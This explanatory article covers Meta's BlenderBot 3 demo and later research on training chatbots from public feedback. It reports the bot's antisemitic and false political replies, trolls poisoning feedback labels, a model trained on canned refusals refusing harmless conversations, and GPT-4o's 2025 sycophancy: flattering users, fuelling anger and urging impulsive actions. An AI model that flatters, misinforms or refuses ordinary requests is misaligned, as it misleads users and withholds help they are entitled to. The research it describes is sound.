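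The consent box does not fully address these critics' objections. It covered people who chose to chat with the bot, but screenshots of a conspiracy theory about Jews also reach Jews who never consented. Meta's best reply is that a research demo with warnings is a better place to discover such failures than a finished product. Meyer found this "actually fair enough", although he worried that testing only in the United States would leave the chatbot with an American bias. Still, Meta could have taken the demo offline for a few days to strengthen the filters without losing much research.

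In The Conversation, a researcher in Cambridge University's engineering department objected to the safeguards themselves. When he sent the bot a racist claim, it said it didn't know about that and asked what he did to relax. He argued that refusing to challenge bigotry is a form of complicity. He and a student had built a system that argues back, which might be better for a user who sincerely holds the view. But a chatbot that argues has to get its facts right, and BlenderBot 3 could not reliably name the president.

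### Why the bot was not another Tay

Many people wrongly assumed that BlenderBot 3 had picked up some of its remarks from users, as Tay apparently had on Twitter. Popular Science ran the headline *Meta's new chatbot is already parroting users' prejudice and misinformation*. Meta had encouraged the misunderstanding by advertising a chatbot that learns from its conversations.

Shuster and colleagues stated in the first footnote of their report that they would train the model in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* reported this correctly at the time. A user's messages could influence later replies in the same conversation, because the model read the conversation and kept notes on it, but they did not change the model for anyone else. The remarks of that first weekend must have come from the model's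 earlier training, its search results, what the user had just written, or some combination of these.

This helps Meta in one respect, since trolls could not corrupt the chatbot for everyone within hours, as they seem to have done with Tay. But it also means Meta cannot blame such corruption for the chatbot's antisemitic conspiracy theories, because the model could already produce them on the day Meta released it.

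It is usually impossible to tell from a screenshot why the bot gave a particular reply. In the Insider conversation that Gruber quoted, an old web page could explain why the bot said that Trump was the current president and had won in 2016, but not why it then said that Biden had run in 2020 and lost.

### Three months of conversations

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), on which Shuster was the last of thirteen authors, analysed a much larger set of 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between 5 August and 17 November 2022. No reliable source gives the date Meta closed the demo, but it was still open after 17 November, when the researchers collected more conversations and used the site to test BlenderBot 3x, the successor they trained on this data.

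The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if the demo's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. This made 60,128 conversations, or 26%, adversarial. They called the threshold relatively arbitrary. It is also fairly low, since one flagged message is enough in any conversation of fewer than 20 messages. The classifier also sometimes made mistakes.

Crowdworkers then judged a sample of about 13,000 messages, with three people voting on each.

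| Crowdworkers' judgement | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's messages inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Users' messages inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Users' messages good | 75.4% | 45.5% |

BlenderBot 3 behaved much better than the people talking to it, even in adversarial conversations. That is a low bar, because users expect better behavior from a company's product than from a stranger online.

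Users' own feedback was also a poor measure of how often the bot was offensive. Users flagged 0.10% of its messages as inappropriate, close to Pineau's early figure, but crowdworkers judged 1.1% inappropriate. Most people who saw a bad message didn't report it. One of the 40 people whom Behrooz and colleagues paid to try the demo reported being too absorbed in a chat to evaluate it until afterwards. Users' reports of inappropriate messages were unreliable too, since crowdworkers rated 46% of the reported messages as good.

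### How a low rate produces a scandal

The bot sent about 2.8 million messages in the conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed. If 1.1% were inappropriate, that is roughly 30,000 messages, or about one for every three adversarial conversations and one for every 15 standard ones. The low percentages and the screenshots are both accurate and do not conflict, since a journalist needs only one inappropriate message for a screenshot.

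Screenshots are good evidence of how bad a chatbot's replies can be, but not of how often it gives bad ones, because people rarely post dull conversations and readers often can't see how hard the user tried to provoke the reply. In the study by Behrooz and colleagues, participants chatted for 10 to 20 minutes while a researcher listened, and their median rating for offensiveness was 1 out of 5. These conversations were probably closer to a typical polite one, although people are less likely to try racist prompts when a researcher is listening.

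The averages also treat all inappropriate messages alike, so a mildly rude joke counts as much as a claim that Jews control the economy. They may miss political falsehoods altogether, because a polite statement that Trump won in 2020 is false but not rude, and the feedback menu grouped incorrect statements with nonsense. The safety classifier could not replace human judgement here, as it scored 51 out of 100 at detecting unsafe messages in the demo's data, compared with 80 to 94 on the datasets used to train it. Part of that gap arises because users never saw the replies it caught, so the unsafe replies left in the data were the ones it had missed.

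The averages also depend on who used the chatbot. Xu and colleagues observed that after the launch many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Zuckerberg, while earlier visitors, who came through advertisements, had been much less adversarial. They partly blamed media coverage and suggested that the page's design also mattered, since role-playing in LIGHT had kept most players well behaved. Their account is plausible, but they published no figures comparing the two groups, and an earlier measurement is some evidence against it. Before the launch, crowdworkers judged about 13% of the messages from users of the smaller BlenderBot 3 rude or inappropriate, compared with 10.3% of users' messages afterwards.

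## Training on users' feedback when some users are hostile

The demo left Meta with a large collection of conversations with the public and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It was not obvious how to train on this data, because ordinary training gives a model text to imitate and so can't make use of a reply that somebody disliked. Some users were also trolls, who might mark an offensive reply as good. Shuster co-wrote three papers on learning from bad replies, and several of his colleagues studied the trolls separately. The group then combined both approaches in BlenderBot 3x.

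### Training a model on what not to say

The last layer of a language model, called a head, gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, added another head, which estimates for every word the probability that the reply stays acceptable if the model chooses it. Ordinary text trains the language head, and examples labelled good or bad train the new one. To write a reply, Director combines the two:

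*p*(word) = *l* × *a*ᵞ / *Z*

Here *l* is the language head's probability, *a* is the acceptability, *γ* sets how much acceptability counts, and *Z* rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In an invented example, a user sends an insult, and the language head gives "idiot" a probability of 0.5, "sorry" 0.3 and "busy" 0.2. The other head rates their acceptability at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. With *γ* = 1, the products are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.16, so after rescaling to sum to 1, the probability of "idiot" falls from 50% to about 10%. With *γ* = 2, it falls to about 1%.

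The two heads share the rest of the network, so Director is nearly as fast as an ordinary model. Two earlier methods that steered each word with a separate classifier were 8 to 40 times slower. On toxic comments from Wikipedia, an automatic classifier judged 60.7% of the ordinary model's replies safe and 90.3% of Director's. Human judges, who looked at 150 replies from each model, were stricter and judged 36% and 71% safe, but the improvement was about as large.

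Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, left the network alone and changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each word of a bad reply, their method picks an alternative at random from the five other words that the model currently scores highest, favouring the likelier ones. If *s*⁻ is the model's raw score for the bad word and *s*⁺ its score for the alternative, the loss is

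log(1 + exp(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺))

If the bad word scores 3 and the alternative scores 2, the loss is 1.31. Once training has moved the scores to 1 and 3, the loss is 0.13, and moving them further apart would lower it only slightly. Nobody checks that the alternative is a good word, so the method relies on the model's other high-scoring words usually being better than a word from a rejected reply.

The model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training starts again with the larger dataset. The share of safe replies to toxic comments rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round and to 99.9% after further rounds. The same classifier labelled the new training replies and scored this test, which could inflate the result, as happened in the group's work on mistaken identity. But the share also rose, from 77.2% to 99.9%, when measured with Perspective API, which works differently.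 Some of the safe replies were odd. The model answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way, asking about pets and mentioning its cat.

### Which feedback helps, and what to do with complaints

A thumbs-down is quick to give but doesn't explain what was wrong. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), which Shuster did not co-author, tested how much more a chatbot learns from detailed feedback. Crowdworkers chatted with several chatbots and gave feedback on every reply, creating the FITS dataset. They initially judged 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's replies good. This rose to 37.0% after training on their complaints, 37.8% using thumbs ratings with Director, and 40.3% after training on better replies that the crowdworkers wrote themselves. Feedback on individual steps, such as a better search query, raised it to 42.0%, or 47.0% when combined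 with thumbs ratings and Director.

Feedback that takes more effort was therefore more useful, but the public has little reason to make the effort. Users of BlenderBot 3 clicked a thumb on only about one message in twenty. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, tried to extract corrected replies from the complaints that people make in the course of a conversation. They kept the thumbs and corrections for 20% of the FITS training data and hid the rest:

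1. They trained a classifier to tell good replies from bad ones, using the user's next message as a clue.
2. The classifier labelled the other 80% of the replies.
3. Another model read each bad reply and the complaint about it, and wrote 60 possible corrections. The classifier picked the best.
4. The chatbot trained on the good replies and the corrections.

If a user complains that the bot has suddenly stopped talking about fruit, for example, the corrected reply goes back to fruit. A complaint like "You are talking nonsense!" gives the corrector much less information about how to fix the reply, so the researchers filtered out such complaints.

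Crowdworkers judged 41.9% of the resulting chatbot's replies good. Adding Director raised this to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% that the best method reached with feedback on every reply. But the method depends on users explaining what went wrong. Given the next message, the classifier was about 95% accurate on FITS, where crowdworkers had to complain after every bad reply. On conversations from the BlenderBot 3 demo, it scored 60% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Shi and colleagues also assumed that users meant well.

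### Simulated trolls

Da Ju, Jing Xu, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston dropped that assumption in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), which Shuster did not co-write. They took 200 messages that crowdworkers had written for earlier research, each reliably labelled safe or unsafe, and divided them among simulated users, about ten to each user. Some users were helpers, who labelled their messages correctly, and the others were trolls. The researchers trained a classifier on all the users' labels and measured its error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

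In the main experiment, half the users were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, which raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. But 60% of all labels were still correct, so a classifier trained on them is right more often than not. To look for suspicious labels, Ju and colleagues split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and checked the labels in the remaining part against its predictions.

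| Method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Delete suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Delete both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Blend labels with predictions | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| Delete false labels with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, deleting all of a user's labels worked less well than deleting individual labels, perhaps because these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly. Combining the two methods worked best and came fairly close to the results achieved with perfect knowledge.

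Soft PURR (per-user robust removal) gives each message a score and deletes those below a cutoff:

score = *αf* + (1 − *α*)*g*

Here *f* is the probability that the checking classifier gives to the user's label, *g* is the average *f* of the same user's other messages, and *α* sets the balance between them. Suppose *α* and the cutoff are both 0.5, and a user has sent three messages:

- The user labelled an insult safe. The classifier thinks this has a probability of 0.2, so the score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.275.
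- The user labelled a greeting unsafe, with a probability of 0.1. The score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.
- The user labelled an ambiguous joke safe, with a probability of 0.6. The score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375.

All three messages are removed. The joke would have been kept if it had been judged on its own, or if the user's other labels had been credible. If the others had averaged 0.9, for example, its score would have been 0.75. Ju and colleagues tried the same idea on 527 messages from the BlenderBot 3 demo and found that looking at a user's other messages helped identify bad ones there too.

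None of these methods worked against "gaslight trolls", Ju and colleagues' term for users who send only subtly hostile messages and mark them all as safe. The researchers considered such trolls realistic. One method matched ordinary training, at 21%, and the others did worse. The checking classifier is poor at recognising subtle hostility, so it also tends to label these messages safe. When it checked labels one at a time, it caught only 12% of the false ones, and most of the labels it deleted were correct. Ju and colleagues suggested that part of the problem was the lack of any correctly labelled messages of this kind.

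### BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues, with Shuster and Weston as joint last authors, then trained on the demo's real conversations. They started with a reward model, which predicts whether people would judge a reply good or bad. After training on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, it agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Removing suspicious users, as in the troll study, raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead gave 88.8%, and combining them with the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%. The test favours crowdworker labels, since it measures agreement with crowdworkers, and it covers only messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed, but their labels still produced a clearly better model with about a quarter as much data.

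The filter's small effect suggests that trolls who lied were not the main problem with the public's feedback. Many people who were rude to the bot apparently still gave honest feedback. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated as good 80.9% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of those without feedback.

The researchers compared training methods on the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, scoring each by the share of replies that the reward model judged good. Imitating users' messages, which had worked in the LIGHT game, lowered the score. Applying the CRINGE loss directly to the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised it from 83.3% to 85.1%. Training on the reward model's labels for all the bot's past replies raised it to 90.4%. A reward model trained only on the public's ratings did nearly as well, at 89.5%, so the public's feedback was quite useful once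 the model had reduced its noise.

Better replies were not safer replies, however. The researchers tested safety separately, in contexts from the demo's most hostile conversations, and tried several additions to the training:

| Training of the small model | Reward score | Safe replies in the most hostile contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Trained for good replies | 90.4% | 59.8% |
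| … and to avoid known unsafe replies | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| … and to give one canned refusal | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| … and to give varied refusals | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| … and taught when not to refuse as well | 90.4% | 99.6% |

The fall from 64.2% to 59.8% may be due to chance. All the safety figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests the test used about 500 contexts, too few to be confident about a gap of 4.4 points. But training for good replies clearly didn't help. Xu and colleagues suggested that the reward model covers many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it rated as good may have been unsafe.

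Training the model only to avoid unsafe replies often made it incoherent, because it wasn't trained on what to say instead. The researchers then replaced unsafe replies in the training data with a canned refusal that called the subject sensitive and suggested a different one. This made the model refuse far too often, even in harmless conversations. Varying the refusal and naming the topic in it fixed most of this problem, probably by helping the model connect refusals with particular subjects. The researchers fixed the rest by adding refusals in safe conversations as bad examples, using the CRINGE loss.

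The results in the table probably overstate how well these methods work. The same new safety classifier chose the unsafe training examples and scored the replies, so the 99.6% figure partly measures how well the model learned to write replies that the classifier labels safe. A refusal also counts as safe, even if the user deserved an answer.

The new classifier scored 98.4 out of 100 at detecting unsafe messages in labelled data from the demo. The old classifier scored 51.4, but the comparison is unfair because the unsafe replies in this data were ones it had missed. On three older datasets the two scored about the same. On a fourth, for which crowdworkers had deliberately written messages that are hard to classify, the new classifier scored 78.7 and the old one 86.2. This drop is worrying because Ju and colleagues had taken their gaslight trolls' messages from the same collection.

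The researchers trained the full BlenderBot 3x, which has 175 billion parameters, in three rounds with the CRINGE loss. The reward model and the new safety classifier labelled the replies, and the researchers discarded approved examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. Before the second round, they added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation because the reward model had missed some of these.

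Crowdworkers then judged replies in 213 conversations. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good. For BlenderBot 3x, the figure was 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, a difference of only a few replies in a sample of this size. Users of the public demo site also preferred BlenderBot 3x. In 957 conversations, they gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for BlenderBot 3. Both models ran with the new safety classifier.

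This is good evidence that the feedback improved ordinary conversation, but much weaker evidence on safety, because the researchers chose the 213 conversations from those with safe contexts. Xu and colleagues concluded that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses in challenging situations, but they ran the tests in hostile contexts on the small models and reported no separate test of the full model with hostile users.

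### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI had trouble with the same kind of feedback on a far larger scale, though trolls had little to do with it. On 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

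The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, explained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. People evidently like agreement and praise, at least at the moment they click.

The filters in the troll study would probably not have prevented a chatbot from learning to flatter users. They detect users whose labels differ from everyone else's, and a user who rewards flattery would not stand out if most others did the same. Xu and colleagues could check the public's preferences against crowdworkers' labels, but crowdworkers might also prefer agreeable replies.

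OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem either. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly off, but the company launched it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials had much the same weakness as the training signal, since both relied on users' immediate reactions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than immediate reactions.
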